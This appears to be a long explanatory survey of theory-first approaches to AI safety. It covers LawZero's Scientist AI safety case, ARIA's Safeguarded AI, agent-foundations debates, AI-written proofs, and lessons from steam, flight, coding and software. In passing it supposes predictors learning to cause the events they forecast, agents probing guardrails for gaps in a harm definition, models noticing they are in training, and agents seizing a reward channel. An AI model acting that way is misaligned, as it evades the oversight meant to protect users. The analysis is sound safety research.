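In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to act, and aim to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. Researchers at LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop the idea, published a formal safety case in July 2026. The safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), relies on two changes to training.

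One change is that the training data record what people said, not whether it was true. If a job candidate says "I agree with you", the data record that the candidate said so, which is true even if the candidate was lying. Whether the candidate agrees is a separate statement, and the model has to estimate its probability. The other change is that training never rewards a prediction for its effects. A forecast that a bank will fail can start a run that makes it fail, so a model rewarded when its published forecasts come true might learn to cause runs.

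The second condition is based on symmetry. If a relabelling of future events leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, training must treat a predictor and its relabelled version alike. In one toy example, a number drifts up or down, and the published forecast influences its drift. Because up and down are symmetric, a predictor that meets the condition cannot steer the number to 5 from both sides, but it could still steer it to 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on which symmetries are available.

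The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of a specified harm by too much even with a guardrail checking its answers. Sort all possible predictors into bands by their training loss. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, and let *C* be the most that training can multiply this share. Then

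$$P(\text{dangerous predictor})\;\le\;C\,R$$

The proof takes only a few lines because most of the result follows from the definitions. The guarantee depends on *C* and *R* being small, and Bengio and colleagues concede that nobody can compute either directly. They argue that *R* is small because serious harm needs many coordinated errors. They imagine a predictor that monitors a mental-health chatbot and must wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users before severe harm results. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

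They offer this as an illustration and say the theorem does not assume independence. But a trained network's errors are often far from independent. A predictor that wrongly classified emotional dependence as harmless might approve all 10,000 messages through that one error. They would presumably reply that honest mistakes are outside the theorem's scope, which is true but leaves users exposed to those mistakes.

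*C* may not be small either. Selection can make a rare trait 500,000 times as common in 76 rounds if attempts with the trait earn 20% more reward. Scientist AI's training would not reward harmful effects, but a dangerous trait could still spread if it happened to accompany better predictions. A factor of 500,000 wouldn't matter with an *R* of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, but with an *R* of one in a million the bound would be 50%. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, though the claim could still be false if the search found none.

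The safety case also leaves out misuse, attacks through carefully chosen questions, and agents built on top of the predictor. Leaving out agents is a serious gap, since a useful system will need to act. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

LawZero, founded in May 2025 according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026), now has money for further research. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. The funding will pay for a Berlin office and a Canadian computing partnership, according to Soltys's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). NVIDIA had donated computing power in July, which LawZero (2026)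 said would be essential for training and evaluating core parts of Scientist AI at scale.

The work on LawZero's *Research* page consists of arguments for the design and experiments on other groups' models. In one experiment, language models could tell when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, which raises the possibility that a model could notice it was in training. The safety case specifies what converting the training data must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for doing it. So the proposal is still some way from a test of whether a predictor trained this way would be as capable as its rivals.

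### What a proof leaves out

The main objection is that a proof covers only the conditions in the model and the requirements in the specification. The warehouse robot is provably safe around people who walk. If someone arrives on a scooter at 5 metres per second, the proof no longer applies, and the designers could not have learned about this risk from the proof. The specification also allows the robot to park in front of a fire exit, because its restrictions apply only while the robot is moving.

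The effect of leaving something out of a model depends on whether the system needs it to work or to do harm. If the system needs it to work, the proof fails and the designers learn that something is wrong. For example, a verifier with an ordinary model of circuits would have rejected Bird and Layzell's accidental radio, because nothing in that model would have made it oscillate. But if the system needs it only to do harm, the proof still succeeds. Engineers can prove that a chip never outputs its secret key, and an attacker can still work out the key from how much power the chip draws.

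Dalrymple and colleagues reply that testing rests on assumptions too. Testers often leave these unwritten, but people writing a proof must state their assumptions, so others can check them. Designers who are unsure of the model or the specification can use several, or a probability distribution over many. They can also make the model more pessimistic by assuming, for instance, that anything in the warehouse might move at 10 metres per second.

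That reply is good for a warehouse, where the designers can also ban scooters. It is weaker for a system that talks to millions of people, because the system's world model would have to include how people respond to what they read. A model pessimistic enough to cover every response would probably rule out most conversations, as the cautious guard in the slot-machine game blocked most arms.

Bengio and colleagues make a similar concession about specifying harm. They write that a definition that could withstand optimisation pressure would "arguably already solve the alignment problem", but they think theirs can be imperfect because training does not optimise against it. This is reasonable for the predictor alone, but less so once the predictor guards an agent, because an agent that keeps trying until an attempt passes is searching for the places where the definition is wrong.

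### The change at Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test the idea in practice. Dalrymple designed its programme, which has £59 million according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

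In November 2025 the agency cancelled an £18 million competition to develop the machine learning part. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. He already thought the competition would probably end without a winner. The money went to tools that AI systems can use to build mathematical models and prove things about them.

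Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gave another reason in May 2026 in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis. Ammann wrote that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

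This choice fits the objection about world models, because software runs in a world that people built and can describe almost completely. The original plan was to prove guarantees about an AI system's actions. Under the new plan, AI systems write software and prove that it is correct. A small trusted program checks each proof, so people can rely on the software without relying on the AI that wrote it. They still have to rely on the specification, and Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on it as proofs become easier to produce. The programme is funding ways for people to examine specifications and to notice when the world stops matching the model.

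The abilities that changed ARIA's plans came from models that companies had trained largely by trial and error. In this case, practice made theory easier to apply, nearly the reverse of what people who want the theory first would expect. The new plan does not make those models reliable, though. Ammann lists their reliability among the programme's open questions because it affects how much they can help.

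By December 2026 ARIA was inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, with a separate team trying to break the results. It had not yet announced the winners of its earlier cybersecurity call. Ammann hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices, where a verified monitor and a backup controller could safeguard an unverified main controller, much like the brakes on the warehouse robot. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

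## Whether there is a theory to find, and time to find it

Physicists have an exact theory of motion, so a verifier can prove that a warehouse robot will stop in time. In 2018 Richard Ngo asked whether researchers should expect a similar theory of intelligence.

### Momentum and fitness

Ngo gave the name "realism about rationality" to the view that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Both are useful scientific concepts. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is roughly the number of descendants an organism is likely to leave, and nobody can calculate it from a short list of traits because it depends on the organism's whole body, genes and surroundings. Ngo was sceptical of this view of intelligence, partly because the known examples, in people, animals and neural networks, are all messy.

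He later narrowed the question to extreme cases. Biologists can say that one finch is fitter than another, but can't easily say what a perfectly fit finch would be. If intelligence works the same way, an account of ideal reasoning on a Jupiter-sized computer might not describe anything that real systems approach as they improve.

Vanessa Kosoy replied that a general theory can be simple even when every instance of it is complicated. A theory of planets can explain which shapes of continent are likely, though nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa. She expected a theory of intelligence to help AI engineers the way complexity theory helps programmers. It rarely gives them the best algorithm, but it helps them recognize when a fast one probably doesn't exist.

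Abram Demski thought intelligence was probably closer to fitness, and that the value of MIRI's research didn't depend much on the answer. Biologists have built a great deal on fitness, idealised as it is. One of his examples was kin selection, the theory of why animals help their relatives. Its best-known result is that a gene for helping spreads when

$$r\,b > c$$

where *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, *c* is the number the helper loses, and *r* measures how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is ½, so the sibling has to gain more than two offspring for each one the helper gives up. A biologist needs estimates of *b* and *c* to use the rule, but not a full account of what makes a bird fit.

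Evolutionary theory has exact equations that take fitness as an input. With reward in place of offspring, one of them gives the rule for how a rewarded habit spreads during reinforcement learning. This kind of theory is therefore already useful in machine learning, but it can't predict which habits will earn more reward, so researchers still have to measure that.

### How much an inexact theory can support

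Rohin Shah put more weight on exactness than Demski did, because engineers build complicated things in layers. A programmer who writes *x* + *y* doesn't think about circuits, since the layer below almost never gives a wrong sum. Shah argued that only a theory with very precise predictions can support many layers. An imprecise theory can still help with the things it directly describes. For example, anyone who understands natural selection can see that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. But MIRI's theory would have to change how people do machine learning, and their work would then have to produce a safe AGI. Shah thought that was too many steps. He was more hopeful about imprecise ideas that directly concern existing machine learning systems.

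Small errors do add up quickly. If each of ten layers works as predicted 90% of the time, independently of the others, all ten work only 35% of the time. If each works as predicted 99.9% of the time, all ten work 99% of the time.

Daniel Filan, who also works on AI safety, replied that engineers can allow for errors, as computer designers allow for failing transistors. If a part fails 10% of the time, a majority vote of three copies will be wrong less than 3% of the time, provided they fail independently. People can therefore build further layers on an inexact theory if they know how inexact it is. Shah doubted that a theory of rationality would have error bounds tight enough to use.

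Demski agreed with Shah that a central question was whether a theory of rationality could be precise enough to build on in layers. But he also described a different way to become confident, from computer security. A security engineer looks for an argument that depends on only a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, rather than trying to predict attackers exactly. Shah answered that these assumptions would have to be about the system people actually build, which is at least one layer away from the theory.

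Shah seems to be right about that, and Soares and Fallenstein had similarly conceded that part of the understanding would have to wait for practical systems. But Shah also granted that building first looks worse if people must get everything right before some sudden change, because they can't gather as much evidence beforehand. Demski worked on theory largely because he was so pessimistic about doing without it, which is a good reason to want a theory but doesn't make one more likely to exist.

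### Mathematics without experiments

Ngo now holds something close to the view he once criticised. In a comment on Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), he wrote that he had changed his position "dramatically over the last few years", and that people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. In 2026 he wrote in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that he thinks the principles of agency are "scale-free", and that evidence from economics and politics can therefore inform technical work on AI. One critic's change of mind is weak evidence that the theory exists. But if he is right about scale, researchers can start testing the theory on companies and governments now, without waiting for a powerful AI.

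Altair works on agent foundations, the study of what agents are, which includes MIRI's older line of research. He thinks this work needs few experiments. He can't experiment on the powerful agents he worries about because they don't exist, and building one to find out how it behaves could be fatal. He also thinks researchers already have the information they need, because they know the rules a learning system follows and the hard part is working out the consequences.

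His model is computability theory. In 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer, Alan Turing defined computation and proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that uses the first to check whether it will itself stop, then does the opposite, stopping if the answer is "it runs forever" and running forever if the answer is "it stops". Either answer would be wrong, so the first program cannot exist, and no experiment could make this proof stronger.

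The proof applies to real machines only because Turing's definition of computation was a good one, and mathematicians had evidence that it was. Other definitions, from Alonzo Church and Kurt Gödel, looked different but covered exactly the same calculations. Researchers have found no comparable agreement among definitions of an agent. Altair writes that he and his colleagues are still working out "what mathematical objects are the right ones".

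Altair also wrote that Turing had wanted to help people build better computers. A commenter objected that Turing was answering a question in pure mathematics, David Hilbert's question of whether a mechanical procedure could decide if any statement of logic is provable. Altair admitted he wasn't very confident of his version, and the commenter's is the usual history. Turing's work is still a good example of mathematics that described real machines before they existed. But it is a weaker precedent for anyone who needs a particular theory by a deadline, because Turing wasn't trying to supply one.

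The longest objection came from an anonymous commenter, who argued that untested mathematics may describe nothing real. People remember the elegant mathematics that later proved useful and forget the far larger amount that never did. Computation may also be unusual in having such a neat definition. Researchers can already test their ideas on people and current AI models, since both behave somewhat like agents. If a theory can't explain either, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it to describe the first dangerous system.

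Another commenter, aysja, replied that most experiments also lead nowhere, and that thought alone had produced some of the most important ideas in science. One example was Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material would be an "aperiodic crystal", an orderly structure without a repeating pattern. The anonymous commenter answered that such ideas succeeded because scientists later tested them.

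Altair conceded much of this. He said he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality, and that he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current systems. After more than three years he didn't have one yet, so he had nothing to test. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how long a theorist can reasonably go without a test. In *Is theory good or bad for AI safety?*, a researcher at PIBBSS, an AI safety research group, describes the danger as "elegance traps", in which theorists whose early results were promising keep extending the same programme long after it has stopped producing new ideas.

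In the same discussion, Cole Wyeth offered one prediction that had apparently come true. He had expected language models to predict sequences from the universal distribution reasonably well without extra training for the task. That distribution weights programs by their length, as the Jupiter-sized computer does. Wyeth calls the connection with ideal reasoning very loose. The result also concerns prediction, while the people who worry most about powerful agents are worried about the agents' goals.

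### Doubts about a theory of deep learning

Researchers who study trained networks can measure every weight, so they are less likely to end up describing something that doesn't exist. Simon and colleagues find that many people still doubt that a theory of deep learning is possible or worth the effort, and their paper answers the common objections.

One objection to expecting a theory of deep learning is that able people have tried for decades to find one and failed. Proponents reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, that the field is now much larger, and that some of the patterns a theory should explain appeared only when models became very big. This is a fair reason not to give the failures of the 1990s too much weight. Proponents add that major sciences have usually taken at least several decades to develop, which is less reassuring to anyone who thinks dangerous systems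 are a few years away.

Another objection is that theorists understand only very simple networks, while language models are far more complex. Simon and colleagues agree that building up to language models will take considerable time, but they point out that theories of single parts are already useful, such as the rule for carrying a learning rate from a small model to a large one. These theories also avoid Shah's problem because they apply directly to the networks people train.

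Shah's problem also arises when people ask about a model's goals. Critics say that a theory of weights and gradients is at the wrong level to explain behaviour. Simon and colleagues, who compare their own theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, answer that researchers also need a psychology of deep learning to study a model's abilities, personality and goals. Mechanistic interpretability, which is still largely qualitative, would connect the other two, so their theory is two steps from the questions that matter most for safety.

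Some critics say the field needs a theory of data instead, but Simon and colleagues think it needs both. Theorists can't ignore data because, by the "no free lunch" theorem, no learning method predicts unseen labels better than any other when results are averaged over every possible way of labelling the examples. Neural networks must therefore succeed because real data have some special structure, which nobody knows how to describe simply. A finished theory of training might then be exact but need a messy input, like the equations of evolution.

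The last objection is that AI will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think it more likely that people working with AI will make the breakthroughs. They add that people need a theory they can understand in order to oversee AI systems, unless they trust those systems to police themselves.

### What cheap proofs change

Simon and colleagues expect theorists to solve their ten main open problems within a decade, while MIRI gave up hope that alignment research would succeed in time. Both judgements depend on how fast people can do theory, but AI systems settled hundreds of open mathematical questions in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved ten major ones. According to the announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000 at OpenAI's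 own prices. The model also wrote each proof in a form a computer can check.

If proofs are this easy to produce, theory that once looked too slow may now be practical. Resolution, a nonprofit launched in 2026, is betting on this and plans to automate much of its alignment research. It argues that "theory unlocks higher automation" because a principled approach makes it easier to choose which directions to pursue, though it describes its projects as bets that could all fail. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that $108 million is certain and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving was formerly Open Philanthropy, where Dewey had recommended only modest funding for MIRI's theory. MIRI had three researchers when Soares wrote his 2015 essay, so lack of people and money may now be a smaller obstacle.

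The less hopeful reading is that proofs were never the main obstacle. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reported in August that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come from questions posed by Paul Erdős, which already had precise statements. The diamond problem does not yet have a precise statement. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis recalls that the hard part of one of his own theorems was finding the right concepts: "Once I got the definitions right, the rest followed more or less organically."

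A commenter in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, an online discussion from summer 2026, gave an example from decision theory of a problem that people must formalise, without losing its relevance to AI, before they can make progress. Suppose a program's code makes it cooperate, and the program tries to work out what would happen if it defected. The statement "this program defects" contradicts the code, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. A theorist first has to decide which consequences should count, and can't settle that with a theorem. In the same discussion TsviBT, who used to work on agent foundations, said he didn't think it was feasible to point mathematicians at "the parts of the problem that matter".

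The evidence on whether AI can find definitions is mixed, and some of it may be out of date. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a discussion that began in March 2026, a colleague of the theorist David Lorell reported that models were good at finding known facts and sometimes completed dense proofs, but were "almost always useless" for anything new. Asked later about newer models, one participant said that they were better at the same things and that it was still unclear how well they could do new theory. In August, Schneier wrote in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* that nobody had yet seen an AI develop a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem.

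Researchers in learning theory describe a better experience in *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research*. They gave a model an informal idea about a chain of agents that each see part of a dataset, and it turned the idea into precise definitions and a theorem. The result had mistakes but was a "great first draft". The researchers note, however, that every phrase in their request already had a standard mathematical meaning. The mathematician Lionel Levine has used Claude and GPT to draft more than 100 pages of open problems in AI safety. He published the collection only in 2026, so it is too early to know how many of the problems matter.

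Proofs that are easy to produce could help indirectly with definitions. Soares and Fallenstein rejected one definition of intelligence because the agents that scored highest under it would probably seize the reward channel. A researcher could use a model to work out the consequences of a hundred definitions and discard those with absurd consequences. That would be progress, although a definition can have sensible consequences and still not describe any system that people build.

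The value of the proofs also depends on what people want from a theory. A machine-checked proof that no person understands can provide a guarantee, as long as the specification is right, but it won't help someone who hopes to become less confused about agents. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) argues that the real product of mathematics is human understanding and that theorems are only its residue.

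Even if AI speeds up theoretical research, a theory may still arrive after dangerous AI. Suppose that without AI's help a theory would be 20 years away and dangerous AI five. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, the theory takes two years and the dangerous system six months. The theory comes first only if AI speeds it up more than four times as much as it speeds up capabilities research. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* expresses unease about this, and the hope that the team's new employer will avoid automation research that might make AI more capable in general. AI may also speed up capabilities research more than theory, because a machine can try thousands of changes to a model and keep those that lower its loss, whereas nobody knows how to score a definition of agency.

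## What earlier technologies show about the order of theory and practice

LeCun can list inventions that came before their theories, from the telescope to the computer, and Soares can list theories that came first, such as Shannon's account of chess. These examples mostly show when something first worked. For a dispute about reliability, it also matters when people could depend on it and what they had to learn first. Steam power became dependable more than a century after it first worked.

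### Steam

Thomas Newcomen built a practical steam engine in the early 1700s, and in 1824 Sadi Carnot published the first theory of how efficient such engines could be. But the early engineers had some contact with science. James Watt, who greatly improved Newcomen's design, knew the chemist Joseph Black, who had discovered that boiling water absorbs heat without getting hotter. *James Watt, Instrument Maker* (2021) describes growing ties between craftsmen and university scholars at the time.

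In *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021), software safety researcher Nancy Leveson compares the two technologies. James Watt opposed high-pressure steam because he expected boilers to explode. Other engineers built high-pressure engines after his patent expired in 1800, and explosions followed. In the United States, 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848.

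Engineers added safety valves, and lead plugs that were supposed to melt if a boiler overheated, but the explosions became more frequent. Leveson says this was because the engineers did not understand what happened inside a boiler and because operators overrode the safety devices to get more work out of the engine.

Thermodynamics would not have solved either problem. Carnot's theory implies that an engine can turn at most this share of its heat into work:

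$$1-\frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

The temperatures are in kelvins, measured from absolute zero. If the engine gives off its waste heat at 40°C, the limit on efficiency is 16% for steam at atmospheric pressure and 31% for the much hotter steam at ten atmospheres. The theory therefore gave engineers another reason to raise the pressure, but they could not use it to predict when a riveted plate would burst. Soares later had a similar fear about AI, that understanding would make systems more capable before it made them safer.

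The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia spent six years studying boiler explosions, partly with the US government's first grant for technological research. It disproved several popular ideas about their causes and published guidelines for building boilers. This work was closer to the controlled experiments that Rahimi and Recht wanted than to a general theory. In 1852 Congress passed a law that reduced steamboat accidents but did not end them. *Learning from Ignorance* (Thomson, 2013) reports that the steamboat Sultana exploded in 1865, soon after a hurried boiler repair, and more than 1,500 people died.

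Leveson wrote in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that boiler accident rates fell quickly only once scientists understood how boilers generate steam, well after 1850. Her earlier essay suggests that rules mattered at least as much. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States, which had only about twice the population. Engineers in both countries had access to the same physics, but Britain had been enforcing high standards for boilers and most American states had not.

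Inspection had limits too. One of the 1905 explosions killed 58 people at a Massachusetts shoe factory about three months after an inspector had examined the boiler. Thomson describes how American engineers then published a national boiler code in 1914, with rules as basic as the minimum distance between rows of rivets. Engineers later gained better steel, reliable welding, ways to detect hidden cracks and a theory of how metal fractures. By about 1970 American boilers almost never exploded, even though modern power stations run at around 160 atmospheres, compared with ten or less in the nineteenth century. Rules based on experience made the old boilers much safer, but engineers probably could not have raised the pressure so far without the science of materials.

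### Flight

When Wilbur and Orville Wright began building gliders, the available theory of lift was poor. Isaac Newton's account of how a fluid pushes on a tilted plate gives roughly a thirtieth of the real lift at an angle of 5 degrees. Experimenters therefore used a formula with measured constants:

$$L = k\,S\,V^2\,C_L$$

Here *L* is the lift, *S* the wing's area, *V* the airspeed and *C*_L a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. The constant *k* converts these into a force. The usual value of *k*, 0.005 in the units of the time, dated from the eighteenth century and was about 50% too high. The Wrights' 1901 glider produced far less lift than they had calculated, and they then worked out a value of about 0.0033. They also built a wind tunnel and measured about 200 wing shapes in it.

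The Wrights flew in 1903 without the modern theory of lift, which Martin Kutta and Nikolai Zhukovsky developed between 1902 and 1906. The Wrights had something more like a scaling law, a simple formula fitted to careful measurements.

The Wright brothers learned to steer by flying gliders before they fitted an engine. They added a movable rudder in 1902 because their gliders kept swinging the wrong way in turns. People sometimes cite the brothers to argue that AI developers should solve control before adding power, but their work is a better precedent for practising on weak systems than for working out control in advance.

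Theory became more important as aircraft got faster. At certain speeds, air flowing past a wing can amplify its vibrations until the wing breaks off. Engineers call this flutter. Finding those speeds by trial and error may destroy the aircraft. In 1935 Theodore Theodorsen published a theory that let engineers calculate them beforehand.

### Communication

Engineers ran telegraphs, telephones and radios for decades before Claude Shannon published his theory of communication in 1948. They generally assumed that reducing errors required slower messages or a stronger signal. Suppose a line flips 11% of the bits (0s and 1s) it carries. If the sender sends each bit three times and the receiver takes the majority, only 3.4% come out wrong. More repetition removes more errors but makes the message take even longer.

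Shannon proved that the sender does not have to keep slowing down. If the line flips a fraction *p* of the bits, at random, it can carry up to

$$C = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of message for every bit sent. With 11% flipped, *C* is 0.5. At any rate below that, some code makes errors as rare as anyone wants, and above it no code can.

Shannon showed that codes chosen at random do well on average, so at least one good code must exist. But random codes were impractical, because a receiver would have to compare each block of 1,000 bits with about 2⁵⁰⁰ possible messages. Engineers developed weaker codes that were good enough for spacecraft and compact discs. In 1993, Claude Berrou and his colleagues presented the first practical codes that came very close to Shannon's limit. They found these "turbo codes" largely by experiment, and theorists later explained why they worked so well.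 Robert Gallager had invented another excellent family of codes around 1960, but the computers of the time were too weak to make much use of it, and most researchers forgot about it until the 1990s.

Engineers knew from Shannon's theory how much their codes could improve, and therefore that it was worth continuing to look for better ones. They took 45 years to get close to the limit he had proved. If someone proved that a highly reliable AI system could exist, engineers might take a similarly long time to build one.

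### Cryptography

People used ciphers for thousands of years without an exact definition of security. Boaz Barak, who teaches cryptography, writes in *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* that he often compares the field's early state to alchemy. One person would invent a cipher, another would break it, and the inventor would patch it. Trial and error works badly for ciphers because a spy who breaks one keeps quiet about it, whereas people notice when a boiler explodes. Germany relied on its Enigma machines throughout the Second World War while Allied codebreakers read many of the messages.

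In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali gave encryption a formal definition of security. Such definitions describe what Barak, in *Lecture 25*, calls a "security game". In one version, an attacker chooses two messages, receives an encrypted copy of one picked by coin toss, and has to guess which message was encrypted. The scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time.

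This definition rules out some schemes that look safe. Suppose voters encrypt "yes" or "no" with a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages but not to decrypt them. If the same word always produces the same encrypted text, an attacker can encrypt "yes" and see which votes match. The attacker can then read every vote without solving the hard mathematical problem that protects the key. A secure scheme therefore has to add randomness. This example is probably the best historical support for Soares's claim that people without a formal account of a problem may not know what the problem is.

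But most proofs of security assume that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve, and nobody has proved those assumptions. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so outsiders can't check whether any came with a security proof. Such a proof would not have helped if the weakness was in the problem it assumed to be hard. The companies describe the field's best practice as trusting systems that survive "repeated attempts to break them". So even in cryptography, where theory has been useful, confidence depends partly on testing.

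### How software became reliable without proof

Tony Hoare published rules for proving programs correct in 1969. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996), he tried to explain why the industry had done so well without them. Twenty years earlier, it had seemed reasonable to predict that errors would severely limit the size of programs. Professional programmers left between one and ten errors per thousand lines, and any of these could in principle bring down a system. At that rate, ten million lines would contain at least 10,000 errors. Yet by 1996 telephone exchanges ran continuously on tens of millions of lines that hardly anyone had tried to prove correct. Of several thousand deaths that one researcher had linked to reliance on computers, only about ten came from software errors.

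Leveson offers another explanation for the small number of accidents, that engineers had been slow to let software control dangerous machines. The designers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, were less careful and replaced the usual hardware safety locks with software checks. The machine gave several patients massive overdoses before the manufacturer put hardware protection back. Radiation dose errors also caused most of the deaths in Hoare's count.

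Hoare attributed software's reliability to the same methods that other engineers use. Designers had to defend their work to experienced colleagues before anyone started programming. When a test failed, good companies fixed the faulty line and also changed the working methods that had produced it. Programmers added checks for situations that should never arise. In some systems, separate programs searched the main data tables for implausible entries and reset them, which raised the average time between crashes from hours to months.

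Hoare was more puzzled that simply fixing bugs one at a time worked, since swatting individual mosquitoes doesn't get rid of a swarm. His explanation was that a few bugs "bite" almost immediately, so programmers find them early, while the great majority hardly ever do. People use even general-purpose programs in very repetitive ways, and most possible paths through the code never run. In a mature system, a typical remaining error might cause trouble once in 5,000 years. If users still report 100 new errors a year, the system must contain about

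$$100 \times 5{,}000 = 500{,}000$$

errors. Fixing all 100 every year for a thousand years would remove only a fifth of them.

A program with half a million errors can therefore be reliable as long as people use it in the usual ways, but attackers deliberately look for unusual ones. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) warns that the standard defences are no longer enough because AI can now easily find and exploit bugs. Hoare's explanation still fits ordinary use, but the same code has become less reliable because more capable attackers now search it for bugs.

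Hoare also thought theory had helped indirectly. IBM's senior managers agreed to ban "jumps", instructions that send a program to another point in its code, after two theorists proved that programmers could always do without them. Research on logic also led to programming languages that automatically reject some mistakes, such as putting text where a number belongs, and that stop one part of a program from interfering with another. These ideas took about twenty years to become common. Hoare did not mind the delay, because a company that adopts unfinished research can fail if the research fails. He also thought practice influenced theory faster than theory influenced practice. Cook (2018) found in *Software quality* that Hoare's question still applied two decades later, since programs had become far larger and formal methods were still uncommon.

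Leveson wanted better evidence that the industry's methods worked. A majority vote of three copies protects computer hardware because parts tend to wear out at different times. Aircraft makers applied this to software by having separate teams each write their own version of the same program. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, independently, the majority is wrong on about three inputs in a million. But people make similar mistakes on hard cases, and several experiments cast doubt on whether the versions failed independently. If the three versions share a tenth of their failures, the majority is wrong on about 100 inputs in a million. Leveson reports that on one experimental NASA aircraft, every software problem in flight tests came from the code that managed the duplicate versions, while the basic control program worked perfectly.

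She also asked whether formal methods made programs more reliable. Some of the best evidence comes from CompCert, a compiler that translates C code into machine instructions. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes of large-scale software proof. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah reported that random testing had found more than 325 bugs in C compilers. They found wrong translations in every other compiler they tested, but none in the part of CompCert that its developers had proved correct.

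### Proofs for existing software

Proof remained rare mainly because it took a lot of work. The seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system, has 8,700 lines of C. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, an average of about two lines of the kernel per person per working day. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected proofs to take much less work with language models, and thought it would not matter if the models sometimes wrote nonsense, because the proof checker would reject it.

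In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, published proofs that Claude had written for 123 widely used open-source libraries. The libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which tests software by feeding it huge numbers of semi-random inputs (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). Claude's proofs cover the same small test programs that OSS-Fuzz uses, but they apply to every input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

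According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 test programs will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. That is a much weaker guarantee than the phrase "verified library" might suggest. An image library that produced a blank image from every photograph could pass, unless the test program checked the output. An application might also use a library in a way that none of the test programs do. The proofs concern code compiled for a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, while most phones and laptops use other kinds of processor.

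These results are still remarkable, and they cover exactly the rare inputs that Hoare's methods didn't address. But nobody can do the same for a whole language model, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a good answer to an arbitrary question. Hoare's own methods don't fully transfer either. Engineers can test a neural network and add checks around it, but they can't ask its designers to justify each step, because training produced the steps. Correcting one fault also usually risks changing the network's behaviour elsewhere.

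### What the cases support

People mostly remember the successes. Historians of technology rarely list machines that inventors abandoned because nobody could make them reliable, or theories that never helped anyone. The five technologies here are not a fair sample either. Nuclear reactors would support the view that theory comes first, since physicists had calculated and measured a great deal about chain reactions before Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in 1942.

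More importantly, people survived every failure in these histories. If a technology's first serious failure had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it. These cases therefore can't refute Soares's argument about failures that nobody can repair. Leveson raises a milder concern, warning that even a few accidents with some modern systems could be disastrous.

"Theory" also means something different in each case.

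| Technology | The theory | What it gave engineers | What else reliability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Thermodynamics | A limit on efficiency | Enforced standards, better steel, ways to find cracks |
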